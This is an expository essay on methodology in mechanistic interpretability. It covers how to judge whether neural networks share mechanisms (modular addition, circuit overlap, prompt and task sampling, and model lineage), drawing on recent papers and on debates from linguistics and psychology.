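*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are two implementations of one abstract algorithm. The paper compares that algorithm to breadth-first search, a standard way to explore a network of points, which stays the same whether a programmer stores the points in a linked list or a queue.

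The abstract algorithm that McCracken and colleagues describe resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. To find 10 + 3 modulo 12, you only need to know that 13 leaves remainder 1 when divided by either 3 or 4, because 1 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves both remainders. A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split up this way. According to McCracken and colleagues, networks instead use approximate groups, where each frequency (a way of spacing the numbers round a circle) narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the frequencies together single out one.

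In December 2025 *On the geometry and topology of representations*, by an overlapping team, took the argument down to the networks' internal values. It starts from the finding that a neuron in the first MLP layer receives, to a good approximation,

cos(θ_a + φ_L) + cos(θ_b + φ_R)

where θ_a and θ_b are the inputs' angles and the phases φ_L and φ_R are fixed for each neuron. If the two phases are equal, the expression can be rewritten as

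(cos θ_a + cos θ_b) cos φ − (sin θ_a + sin θ_b) sin φ

The layer now depends on the inputs only through two sums, which are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint, so its values lie on a flat disc. If the phases are unrelated, the layer keeps four separate numbers and its values lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The disc is a projection of the torus. Under these assumptions, the clock's summed angle can't appear in the first layer.

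To see which case occurs, the team trained 703 networks of each of four designs with modulus 59: constant attention, learnable attention, and two plain MLPs, one that adds the two inputs' vectors and one that keeps them side by side. For each neuron, they recorded the input pair that excited it most, which has a = b if the phases are equal. In both attention designs, these pairs clustered along a = b. The distance between the two attention designs' distributions was about 0.03, where zero means identical, compared with 0.29 for the two plain MLPs. In a separate set of 100 networks per design and depth, the team counted the holes in the shapes that the values formed. Both attention designs mostly had a disc in the first layer, while the side-by-side MLP had a torus. The team also downloaded Zhong and colleagues' example networks and found that the supposed clock had the same disc as the pizza.

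This is good evidence that the first layers are alike, but the paper's appendices show remaining differences. Zhong and colleagues' other test, gradient symmetricity, finds the direction in which a small change to each input's vector would raise an answer's logit fastest. It then measures how closely the two inputs' directions agree. The two attention designs differed by 0.78 on this test, which the paper calls a very strong difference. Scores for individual networks overlapped, so the test can't sort them reliably. Some neurons in the learnable-attention networks also had an added term that depends on a + b, as a clock would need.

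| Level of description | Constant and learnable attention compared |
|---|---|
| Answers | The same |
| Abstract algorithm | The same |
| Shape of first-layer values | Nearly the same |
| How outputs respond to each input | Different on average, with overlap |

The verdicts can conflict even if every measurement is correct. Zhong and colleagues compared how outputs depend on inputs, while the later teams compared an abstract template and the shape of a layer. A claim such as "transformers learn modular addition by the same mechanism" is neither true nor false until someone chooses which of these criteria defines "same."

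Researchers still use both descriptions. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) cites clock and pizza as different algorithms and also cites the unifying account. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, separate an algorithm from the circuit that implements it. They trained MLPs on addition modulo 31 and found the same periodic computation under every training method that generalised. Standard training concentrated it in the equivalent of 154 of a layer's 256 neurons, while a method that evened out the learning signal spread it over 254. The concentrated circuits adapted to subtraction about twice as fast, but the spread-out ones were more robust to losing neurons. Researchers should probably count these as different circuits when they want to prune networks, but not when they want to know how networks add.

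Sager and colleagues also show why a good fit is weak evidence that networks use the same mechanism. The clock formula still explained 81 per cent of the variance in artificial data built from the pizza formula. They therefore checked whether adding the pizza formula improved the fit to their networks, and it hardly did. Their networks have no attention, yet they also scored at least 0.976 on distance irrelevance, higher than Zhong and colleagues' clock. *On the geometry and topology of representations* suggests that this is because the score mainly detects whether a neuron's two phases differ. A high score would then rule out the pizza mechanism without showing that a network uses the clock.

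### Features that match after a rotation

The rotation rule from *Polymorphism Is Rotation* is much stricter than allowing any map, because rotations preserve lengths and angles, and a single rotation has to line up all of one training run's features with another's. Some rotation can always line up one feature with another, but lining up thousands at once would be hard to do by luck.

The evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that detect features in a model's activations and rebuild the activations from them. The study used nine seeds of Pythia-70m and several seeds of a 104,000-parameter transformer trained to track nested brackets. An autoencoder trained on one seed usually failed on another, and in most layers it did worse than guessing the average activation. With a rotation between the seeds fitted on one batch of text, the same autoencoder explained 85 to 99 per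 cent of the variance in Pythia's activations. The rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones, which makes sense if nothing in training favours particular axes.

However, reconstruction is an easy test to pass. In the toy model, the same kind of autoencoder explained 94 to 98 per cent of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations, almost as much as in the rotated activations. A high score may therefore show only that two sets of points have a similar overall shape. On a test of whether individual features were active on the same text, the average correlation in Pythia rose from nearly zero to between 0.25 and 0.44 after rotation. This is a real improvement but falls well short of a shared set of features.

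Another result is hard to reconcile with random rotations. In Pythia's intermediate layers, at least 99 per cent of the features in one seed's autoencoder had a close counterpart in another's before any rotation, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9. If the seeds' axes were randomly rotated, the best match for a typical feature should have a similarity of around 0.2. This may be because the autoencoders started from the same initial values and kept much of them, in which case the match is weak evidence about the models.

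The study fixed its thresholds in advance, which made its failures clear. In the toy model, the weights of two seeds after alignment had to differ by a mean squared error below 0.001, but they differed by 0.26 to 0.30. The effects of removing components in one seed had to predict those in another with a correlation above 0.99, but the correlation was 0.52 to 0.69. Three of four pairs still passed the behavioural test. The seeds matched in what they computed and, up to a rotation, in the broad shape of their activations, but the study didn't establish that they share a causal mechanism.

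### The same argument about languages

Linguists have had a similar dispute about how abstract a description may be. Evans and Levinson argued that almost no property is common to all languages. One of their counterexamples is that English moves the question word to the front, as in "Who did you come to see?", whereas Chinese, Japanese and Lakhota leave it in place, as in "You came to see who?"

Generative linguists, who follow Noam Chomsky in looking for a grammar common to all languages, consider this kind of analysis superficial. Many of them have held that Chinese also moves the question word, but at a level of structure that speakers don't pronounce, so it would not be a counterexample. Steven Pinker and Ray Jackendoff were among those who replied to Evans and Levinson. Their reply is titled "The reality of a universal language faculty", according to Cognition and Culture's *Is there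 a language instinct?*

Evans and Levinson had anticipated this move, calling it a serious misconception that linguists can resolve differences by positing a "more abstract formal level at which individual language differences disappear". They complained that experts either could not state the common structure clearly or did not agree on it. In their response to the commentaries, *With diversity in mind* (2009), they defended descriptions that stay close to the surface, arguing that these distort the data less.

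Their complaint suggests a reasonable test for abstract claims about networks. An abstract description that no network could contradict would deserve the same suspicion as an unpronounced movement with no independent evidence. McCracken and colleagues' algorithm does fairly well on this test. It predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their trained networks fitted that curve closely, though they could have failed to. The prediction does not apply to MLPs with one hidden layer and fixed input codes, which learn every available frequency (29 for modulus 59).

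### A coding sheet

A coding sheet turns the rule into instructions that a second researcher can follow without knowing the hypothesis. The sheet proposed here is for claims about the induction circuit and is based on Trott's axes. Its thresholds are illustrative. A team would set its own using pilot models, then exclude those models from the sample.

| Item | What the coder does | What the coder records |
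|---|---|---|
| 1. Function | Runs 500 strings of random tokens, each repeated once, and lists the heads that give at least 0.4 of their attention to the token after the earlier occurrence and raise its logit | Present if there is at least one such head |
| 2. Necessity | Ablates the listed heads, then 20 random sets of the same number of other heads | Present if accuracy falls at least 30 points further than with any random set |
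| 3. Relation | Ablates the previous-token heads in earlier layers and measures the listed heads' attention again | Present if that attention falls by at least half |
| 4. Position | Divides the strongest head's layer number by the number of layers | A number between 0 and 1 |
| 5. Development | Repeats item 1 on each saved checkpoint | Tokens seen at the first pass, or "no checkpoints" |
| 6. Configuration | Fits one rotation to the reference model on half the texts and compares the heads' outputs on the other half | Cosine similarity, with the score of a random-weight network beside it, or "different width" |

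Items 1 to 3 can also be coded "absent" or "unclear". A result is unclear if it is within a tenth of the threshold, or if repeated extraction runs give different results, since circuit-finding methods are noisy. "Not tested" is a separate code, because failing to measure a circuit is no evidence that it is absent.

Items 1 to 3 determine the verdict. If all three are present, the model has the same mechanism. If 1 and 2 are present but 3 is absent, it has the same function by a different mechanism. Olsson and colleagues' altered one-layer models should fall into this category. If 1 or 2 is absent, the model lacks the circuit as defined. Any other combination is undecided. Items 4 to 6 let the team make a narrower claim later, for example about when the circuit forms.

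Somebody other than the coder should replace the models' names with arbitrary labels and add a random-weight network and a disguised copy of the reference model. The coder should not know which models the team expects to match. An experienced coder may still recognise a model family from its width and number of layers, but fixed thresholds leave little room for that knowledge to affect the coding.

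Two people should code at least some of the models independently, and the team should report how far they agree beyond chance. Suppose they agree on 18 of 20 models, or 0.90, and each marks 80 per cent of models as having the circuit. Coders who guessed at those rates would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of models. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for chance, is then (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69, well below the raw agreement of 0.90. If the disagreements come from one badly worded item, the team should rewrite it before anyone reveals the models' names, and then recode every model.

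## Sampling prompts, tasks and extraction runs within one model

Two coders can agree perfectly about a circuit even if other prompts would have produced a different one. An extraction run is one application of a circuit-finding method to one model with one set of prompts and settings, so it is a sample of one. If a researcher runs the method once on each of two models and gets two different circuits, the models may differ, or the method may give a different circuit every time. Repeating the run on the same model is the only way to tell which.

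### Jaccard overlap

Most studies compare circuits by their Jaccard overlap, the number of parts that two circuits share divided by the number of distinct parts in the two together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If circuit A consists of connections 1, 2, 3 and 4, and circuit B of connections 3, 4 and 5, they share two of five distinct connections, so their Jaccard index (J) is 0.4. Identical circuits score 1 and circuits with nothing in common score 0. Two circuits of equal size with J = 0.4 each contain 57 per cent of the other's connections, so J can be well below the proportion they share.

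Large circuits overlap more by chance. The Jaccard index J for two random circuits will be about 0.05 if each contains 10 per cent of a network's connections, and about 0.18 if each contains 30 per cent. A reported overlap therefore needs to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. It also needs to be compared with the overlap between repeated runs on one model, because circuits from two different models are unlikely to match better than circuits from the same model.

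Jaccard overlap also requires the parts to have comparable labels. Head numbers are arbitrary, so comparing parts by number makes sense only between a base model and its fine-tuned copies, or between checkpoints of one run. For models trained separately, a researcher has to sort the heads by role first.

### Seventy-five circuits for one task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much circuits vary when the model and the task stay fixed. In the copying task, a prompt contains five words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again, and the model has to produce the target. The team varied only how common the words were in the Pythia models' training data. They used five conditions, four frequency bands and a control that mixed the bands, and drew three fresh sets of words for each. They extracted a circuit for each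 set in each of five Pythia models, for a total of 75 circuits.

The ACDC method goes through a model's connections one at a time. It replaces the signal on each connection with its value from a corrupted prompt. Here, the corrupted prompt has random words where the first five words should recur. If the output changes by less than a set threshold, ACDC discards the connection.

| Model | Overlap, same band with different words | Overlap, different bands |
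|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

Word frequency had a statistically reliable but tiny effect on the circuits. Most of the disagreement was already present between runs on the same frequency band. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21 to 27 per cent of connections appeared in all three runs on a band. If someone extracted one circuit from this model and one from a fine-tuned copy and found an overlap of 0.37, that would be no evidence that fine-tuning had changed anything.

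Different connections could still mean different mechanisms, so Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the circuits transferred. They started with a core of connections that appeared in all five conditions, added the other connections selected for one band, and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others:

transfer efficiency = (average gain on other bands) / (gain on the same band)

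In Pythia-1.4B, the added connections raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others, so the ratio was 0.97. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by 0.010. Across the five models, the ratio ranged from 0.81 to 0.97, so connections that seemed specialised for rare words helped almost as much with common ones.

Alone, the strict core recovered only 71 per cent of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and 14 per cent in the largest. A looser core, made of connections found in at least three of the five conditions, closed at least 99 per cent of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. Redundancy probably explains the difference. When several routes can do the same job, a pruning method keeps one of them, and small differences in the prompts determine which one. Requiring a connection to appear in every run therefore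 discards parts of the mechanism just because they have substitutes.

A finding of no difference is informative only if the test could have detected one. As a positive control, the team trained ten four-layer transformers on a task where a cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model had to copy from the prompt or ignore it and use a memorised table. Separate ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. In those six, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789, circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.211, and transfer efficiency between rules was −0.056. The procedure can therefore detect two mechanisms, at least in tiny models trained to have them. It is less certain that it would detect two competing mechanisms in an ordinary pretrained model.

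The 75 circuits are not fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits extracted from rarer words scored 92.1 per cent on more common words, but circuits from more common words scored only 71.7 per cent on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, which contained most of the others. Their smaller replication on subject-verb agreement supports this explanation, because the rare-word circuits in that task were not consistently larger and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. A researcher who extracts a circuit only from common words may still miss connections the model needs for rare ones.

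The study covers one model family, two tasks and one way of varying the prompts. ACDC also kept or discarded each connection at all token positions together, so the study could not detect bands that used the same connection at different positions. Repeating the extraction also takes a lot of compute, about 736 GPU hours for the 75 circuits, or nearly ten hours each. The team recommends at least three runs per condition, and five for models with a billion parameters or more.

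How researchers evaluate a circuit can hide this variation. Many studies keep a component's entire output if any one of its connections is in the circuit. When Bayat Makou and colleagues evaluated the strict core this way, its accuracy rose by 0.22 in the smallest model and 0.85 in the largest, because connections outside the core contributed much of the accuracy.

### A circuit for one task, or for every task?

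Circuits can also overlap for reasons largely unrelated to the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) covers six tasks in five models: addition, Boolean logic, name completion, multiple-choice questions about colours, easy science questions and hard science questions. Two of the models are instruction-tuned versions of two others, so the five come from three weight lineages. Li and Subramani extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, then tested whether the same parts recurred across prompts and whether those parts mattered more for that task than for others.

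To measure recurrence, let C_i be the circuit for prompt i, and let S_P be the set of parts that appear in at least a share P of the prompts' circuits. Then

Reuse@P = average over prompts of |S_P ∩ C_i| / |C_i|

If one prompt's circuit has 20 parts and 17 of them are in S_P, that prompt contributes 0.85. To measure specificity, let Δ(A, B) be the drop in accuracy on task A after ablating task B's circuit. Then

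specificity gap = Δ(A, A) − average of Δ(A, B) over the other tasks B

Suppose ablating the addition circuit lowers the model's accuracy on addition by 60 points, and ablating each of the other five tasks' circuits lowers it by 58 points on average. The gap is only 2 points, so it would be misleading to call the first circuit an addition circuit.

Li and Subramani used two extraction methods. EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each part's activations, and RelP replaces the gradients with a different rule for passing credit back through the layers. These are their results for circuits made up of the top-scoring tenth of the parts, with P at 50 per cent.

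| Parts | Method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Single MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Single MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks were consistent across prompts but barely specific to their task, while circuits made of neurons were task-specific but had little in common across prompts. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. An addition circuit with the same composition in a second model would be weak evidence that the two models add in the same way, because both circuits might consist mainly of components that the models need for every task. A claim about a shared mechanism therefore needs other tasks as controls.

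The extraction method can affect a circuit more than the task does. For the same task in the same model, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Someone who used EAP-IG on one model and RelP on another could easily report that the models work differently when the difference comes only from the methods. Someone who used EAP-IG throughout could report a shared mechanism for addition and science questions when the overlap may come from the method.

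Part of the 0.56 overlap probably arises because the circuits draw mostly on the same small set of MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which only 26 are MLP blocks, but MLP blocks made up over 93 per cent of the EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma models. If two circuits each have 23 components, 22 of them MLP blocks, they must share at least 18 of those blocks, whatever the tasks are. This is a good reason not to interpret raw overlap as a shared algorithm.

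Two extraction methods can find different circuits and still support the same conclusion. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their analysis with EAP-IG, whose circuits had an overlap of 0.28 to 0.60 with ACDC's, and again found no consistent advantage for circuits tested on their own frequency band. Getting the same result from two methods is stronger evidence than high overlap between circuits from a single method.

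### How ties can manufacture agreement

Even with one extraction method, the overlap depends on which object a researcher extracts and how the comparison handles tied scores. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next command in short logical proofs written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They compared an ordinary model with one whose training fixed 75 per cent of its weights at zero.

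From each model, Sheng and Fu extracted a compact circuit that preserved the predictions, a wider graph that also included the parts feeding information in and out, and a graph pruned until the error reached a set limit. These objects contain different kinds of parts, so they compared each only with its counterpart in the other model. They then averaged the results separately for attention heads and for groups of similar connections. The two models' lists of the ten heads with the most connections in each graph overlapped by 0.666. The groups of connections overlapped by 0.163, hardly above the 0.155 expected by chance.

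The high figure for heads depended on ties. Many heads had equal scores, and the program listed tied heads in numerical order. If 100 heads tie for first place in both models, taking the first ten by number selects heads 1 to 10 both times, so the overlap is perfect even if the models have nothing in common. When Sheng and Fu chose at random among tied heads, the overlap fell from 0.666 to 0.028, although the circuits and scores had not changed.

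The low figure shows that the original agreement was an artefact. It doesn't show that the models use different mechanisms, since they were trained separately and their head numbers need not correspond. The random baseline also mattered for repeated runs. Two extractions from the same model had a connection-group overlap of 0.78 to 0.80, only slightly above the 0.75 to 0.77 that random selections of the same size scored in the sparse model.

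Sheng and Fu recommend that authors state the object they extracted, the threshold, the rule for ties, the random baseline and the level at which they compared circuits. Authors should fix these choices before they see any overlap, just as they should decide in advance when to call two mechanisms the same.

### Changing the prompt template

Li and Subramani's study uses a name-completion task that is one of the best known in interpretability. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should answer "Mary", the indirect object. In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues published a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small. They described its algorithm as finding the names, discarding any that occur twice, and outputting the remaining name.

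Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote prompts on which this algorithm should fail. Their DoubleIO prompts insert "Mary was happy", so that both names occur twice. TripleIO prompts also add "Mary sat on a bench". The table gives the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Faithfulness is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's, and ideally equals 1.

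| Prompts | Full model | Circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit did much better than the model it was supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to how the circuit was tested. To run a circuit alone, researchers replace everything outside it with average values. The published circuit has a path from the second "John" to the heads that detect repeated names, but no such path from a second "Mary", because Mary never occurred twice in the original prompts. When run alone, the circuit therefore detects only the repeated John, so it suppresses John and gets the right answer. The full model detects both repetitions and is less confident.

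New circuits extracted from the altered prompts contained every component of the original, with edge overlaps of 92 and 85 per cent, and differed only in having added connections from the extra words. The three-step description therefore failed to generalise even though the components generalised well. A study that used only the original template would have missed this failure, even if it had tested the circuit in twenty models.

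Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt of this task. Their prompts covered both orders of the names and 15 wordings, such as sentences that start with "While" or "Then". In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clusters, one for each order of the names, and the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller clusters based on the wording.

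Results like this make prompt sampling necessary. A team that used only one name order would see half of GPT-2's behaviour and might mistake an effect of the order for a property of the model. If the team varied the order but kept one wording, it would underestimate the variation in Pythia.

Franco and colleagues also found that head 9 of layer 9 in GPT-2 copied the name under both orders but received different signals from earlier layers. When the right name came second in the pair, an automated description labelled one signal as marking the second item of a pair. When it came first, the signals were more general. Two circuits can therefore share a component that relies on different information in each. But the team didn't test whether circuits from one cluster worked on prompts from another, and the frequency study shows that different-looking circuits may do the same thing.

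A simple task such as addition can also divide into parts. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) treats a task as a distribution of inputs and answers that can be split into subtasks. Sun split addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight, and scored the importance of every connection in Gemma-2-2B for each subtask. Grouping circuits whose importance rankings correlated at 0.6 or more produced roughly five families. For example, one family contained sums with a longer first number, and another contained sums with a longer second number. The division seems to matter, because swapping the lengths of the two numbers sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20 points.

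With a threshold of 0.4 there was only one family, and as the threshold approached 1 every subtask became its own family. Whether Gemma-2-2B has one addition circuit or five therefore depends partly on the threshold chosen. In either case, a study that tests only two-digit sums has sampled one of the 64 cells.

### Clark's argument about items

Psychologists faced this problem with words long before it arose with prompts. In 1973 Herbert Clark criticised it as the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells Clark's example, which came from an earlier paper by Coleman. Suppose that people are equally good at some task with nouns and with verbs. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs, tests many people, and finds a significant advantage for nouns. Another picks different words and finds a significant advantage for verbs. Each can repeat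 the experiment on new participants with the same words and get the same result. Testing more participants makes the first experimenter surer about the nouns and verbs tested, but not about nouns and verbs in general.

The experimenters treated the participants as a sample but overlooked that the words were also a sample. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with no real effect. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for variation only among participants, or only among items, produced false positives at ten or more times the intended rate, so a test with an intended rate of 5% could give a false positive half the time.

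Ball and colleagues showed that the same mistake is easy to make with language models. They asked GPT-4 to count how often a word occurred in a list, with 500 lists per condition. For lists of 20 items, accuracy was 48.2 per cent when the question came before the list and 76.2 per cent when it came after. When they kept the first wording but replaced "mango" and "peach" with "airedale" and "aspidistra", accuracy was 29.6 per cent. The usual margin of error for the first figure is about 4 points, but it covers only the choice of list, not the choice of wording or of words, which mattered far more. This statistical point holds even if newer models count perfectly well.

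Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999) gave a sensible reply to Clark in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, objecting to common misuses of the argument. As Schuurman (2011) summarises their position, researchers often match their items carefully or rotate them through the conditions, which greatly reduces the bias that arises when one condition happens to get easier items. The interpretability equivalent is to run identical prompts through every model, which is easy and worth doing.

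Even when two models see identical prompts, the apparent difference between them could shift with the template, because models can react differently to the same change. GPT-2's circuits depended on the order of the names, and Pythia-160M's on the wording. A comparison on identical prompts is therefore fair only for the template used. To generalise further, a researcher has to sample templates and treat them as a source of variation, which can be done with random effects in a regression.

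### How tasks get chosen

Tasks are items too, and researchers rarely draw them at random. Activation patching measures behaviour with a single number, so tasks with one-token answers are convenient. It also needs a corrupted prompt that changes the right answer and little else. For example, changing "The keys on the cabinet" to "The key on the cabinet" changes the correct next word from "are" to "is". A request to summarise a report is much harder to corrupt in this way.

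The model must also be able to do the task. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried a version of their copying task with the target before the repeated words instead of after them. The model got every prompt wrong, so there was no circuit to extract. Each of these requirements is reasonable, but together they favour short, clear-cut tasks on which models succeed. A mechanism shared across such tasks may not extend to long or open-ended ones.

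An analysis may score only the first token even when the answers are longer. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) included a task in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* in which the model spells out "2 * 1 + 3" as "two times one plus three". Their main analysis scored only the first token of the answer, so the circuit they extracted is for producing "two". They designed the parsing tasks so that the first token would reveal the model's decision, and ran a separate check on whole sequences.

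In other respects, their choice of tasks is a good example to follow. They chose ten tasks to separate the ability required from the format of the prompt. Some tasks present a sum in numerals and others in words, and some present a sum without asking for its result. Across five models, the circuits for calculating were similar in both formats, but spelling out an expression used different circuits from calculating it. If the team had compared only sums in numerals with sentences in words, they couldn't have known whether a difference between circuits was due to the arithmetic or the digits.

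Galton's problem arises again when we count tasks. *CausalGym* (2024) includes three tasks on number agreement between subject and verb, which differ in the phrase between the two. Three more do the same for reflexive pronouns such as "themselves", and four concern "any" and "ever" after two kinds of clause. These ten tasks are useful for studying grammar in detail, but a mechanism that appears in all ten has not appeared in ten independent tasks. Each variant of a template adds some information, but less than an unrelated task would.

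The benchmark's scores are similar within some groups of tasks that share a label and vary widely within others. In one set of results for an intervention method called DAS, the four "any" and "ever" tasks scored between 5.2 and 6.4, and the six agreement tasks between 3.6 and 4.6. But five tasks on garden-path sentences, which mislead the reader at first, ranged from 3.5 to 9.9. A shared label is therefore a reason to suspect that tasks are dependent, but the degree of dependence needs to be measured.

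### A procedure for sampling within a model

The following procedure combines practices from these studies with Clark's argument, but neither the combination nor the suggested numbers are established practice. The running example is the claim that a particular model uses induction heads to retrieve information from its prompt.

1. **Define the task class.** Say what the model must do, and what the class excludes. For example: "The answer occurs word for word earlier in the prompt, which is at most 500 tokens long." If the method can handle only one-token answers, that limit belongs in the claim.
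2. **List the candidates before extracting anything.** Collect a few dozen tasks from benchmarks, earlier circuit studies and ordinary uses of the model. Keep a record of every task that drops out because the model fails at it or because nobody can write a corrupted prompt. If half the list disappears, the claim covers only the other half.
3. **Stratify the list.** Put variants of one template in the same group, then arrange the groups by features that might affect the mechanism, such as code or prose, names or numbers, and short or long gaps between the information and the question.
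4. **Draw tasks at random, one from each group before a second from any.** Add two or three tasks from outside the class as controls for specificity.
5. **Vary the templates.** Write at least three for each task. Change the order of the elements as well as the wording, and use both rare and common words. Include one variant on which the proposed algorithm should fail, as DoubleIO does.
6. **Repeat the extraction with fresh prompts.** Three runs per condition is a reasonable minimum, with five for larger models. Choose the threshold on mixed prompts that don't belong to any of the conditions under comparison, break ties at random, and run a second method on part of the sample. Then test each circuit on the other runs' prompts, and keep the connections that most runs found.
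7. **Report the spread.** Give the results for each task, template and run as well as the average.

Few teams can afford many runs of everything, so it matters where they spend them. Suppose the outcome is the drop in accuracy after ablating the induction heads. If a team draws T tasks at random, writes K templates for each and makes R runs per template, the uncertainty of the average is approximately

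standard error = √( s_task²/T + s_template²/(T × K) + s_run²/(T × K × R) )

where each s is the standard deviation at that level. Take invented values of 10 points between tasks, 6 between templates and 4 between runs. A budget of 36 runs then gives the following results.

| Tasks | Templates per task | Runs per template | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 36 | 11.7 points |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 6.1 points |
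| 12 | 3 | 1 | 3.1 points |

Thirty-six runs on one prompt template give a very precise estimate for that template but provide almost no information about the class of tasks. Spreading the runs over twelve tasks is far better, although a team needs some repeated runs to measure how noisy its method is. A practical compromise is to repeat the extraction on two or three of the tasks and run it once per template on the others. If several of the tasks are closely related, the true uncertainty will be larger than the formula gives.

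The report for one model might then read: "Ablating the induction heads reduced accuracy by 45 points on average over 12 tasks, with task averages from 27 to 62. Results for a single template typically differed from the task's average by 6 points, and repeated runs by 4." If a second model shows a drop of 20 points on one of these tasks, with one template and one run, readers can tell from this spread that the first model might have produced nearly the same figure. If the second model's drop is smaller than the first's on 11 of the same 12 tasks, with the same templates, the difference is much more likely to come from the models.

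## Tracing which models are related

If the same gap between two models appears on 11 of 12 tasks, it probably comes from the models, but they may still not be independent cases. Vicuna-7B-v1.5 comes from the research group LMSYS and CodeLlama-7B from Meta, yet both began as copies of Llama 2. Researchers should record such links before they choose a sample, because once they know which models have the circuit, it will be tempting to call those models unrelated.

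Public records of how models are related are patchy. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, hosted about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. It does not require uploaders to name a model's parent, and it does not check the entries. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, cite an earlier count in which more than 60 per cent of the models had no parent listed.

### Four routes to resemblance

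*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) sorts pairs of models into those with a shared base, those from the same series and those of independent origin. Sampling needs a finer division, because models of independent origin may still have learned from the same text or from each other. Models can therefore be related through inherited weights, a shared developer recipe, shared training data or contact, meaning that one learned from another.

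Models that inherit weights from the same model are like descendants of a common ancestor. The ten fine-tuned copies of one base model are related in this way. Pruned and merged models also inherit weights from the models they were made from.

A shared recipe links models that one developer trained separately, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. The same team chose their architecture and training pipeline. This is also closer to inheritance than to borrowing, since a developer passes its habits from one release to the next, although no language hands down its habits without its words. Chen and colleagues found traces of shared recipes in the weights. They measured the overall size of each weight matrix W,

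t(W) = √(sum of the squared entries of W)

then listed the sizes layer by layer and correlated one model's list with the other's, stretching the shorter list if the models differed in depth. In a collection of more than 110 pairs, models from the same series generally scored higher than models of independent origin and lower than models with a shared base.

Models can share training data, such as pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. This resembles areal contact, in which languages in the same region grow alike despite having different ancestors.

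Contact in the narrow sense corresponds to borrowing. It means training on text generated by another model, or distillation, in which a developer trains a student model to imitate a teacher's outputs. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B started from different companies' models but were distilled from the same teacher.

The comparison with languages is imperfect. Latin has no native speakers today, but Mistral 7B is still available alongside the models derived from it, so a careless sample can count a parent and its child as two cases. Merging gives a model several parents, which a family tree can't show. The published recipe for Monarch-7B, for example, mixes three models in the proportions 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. Linguists can search a language's vocabulary for loanwords, but most developers keep their training data private, so researchers often can't check whether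 two models share it.

### Start with records and weights

Researchers should start with the developer's own documents. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, includes an indicator for whether they name the models theirs derives from and the method used, such as fine-tuning, merging or distillation. A developer can also satisfy the indicator by stating that the model has no parent. Researchers should record such a statement separately from a model card that mentions no parent, because the omission is not evidence that there was none.

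Weights provide a check on the documents. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, test whether two models started from separate random initial weights. Their test relies on the fact that the neurons in an MLP block have no natural order, for the same reason that attention heads have none:

1. For one layer, compare the incoming weights of every neuron in model A with those of every neuron in model B.
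2. Find the one-to-one matching of neurons that gives the greatest total similarity.
3. Check whether the matching preserves the order, so that neuron 1 goes with neuron 1, neuron 2 with neuron 2, and so on. If the models started separately, every order is equally likely, which yields an exact p-value (the probability of so orderly a match by chance).
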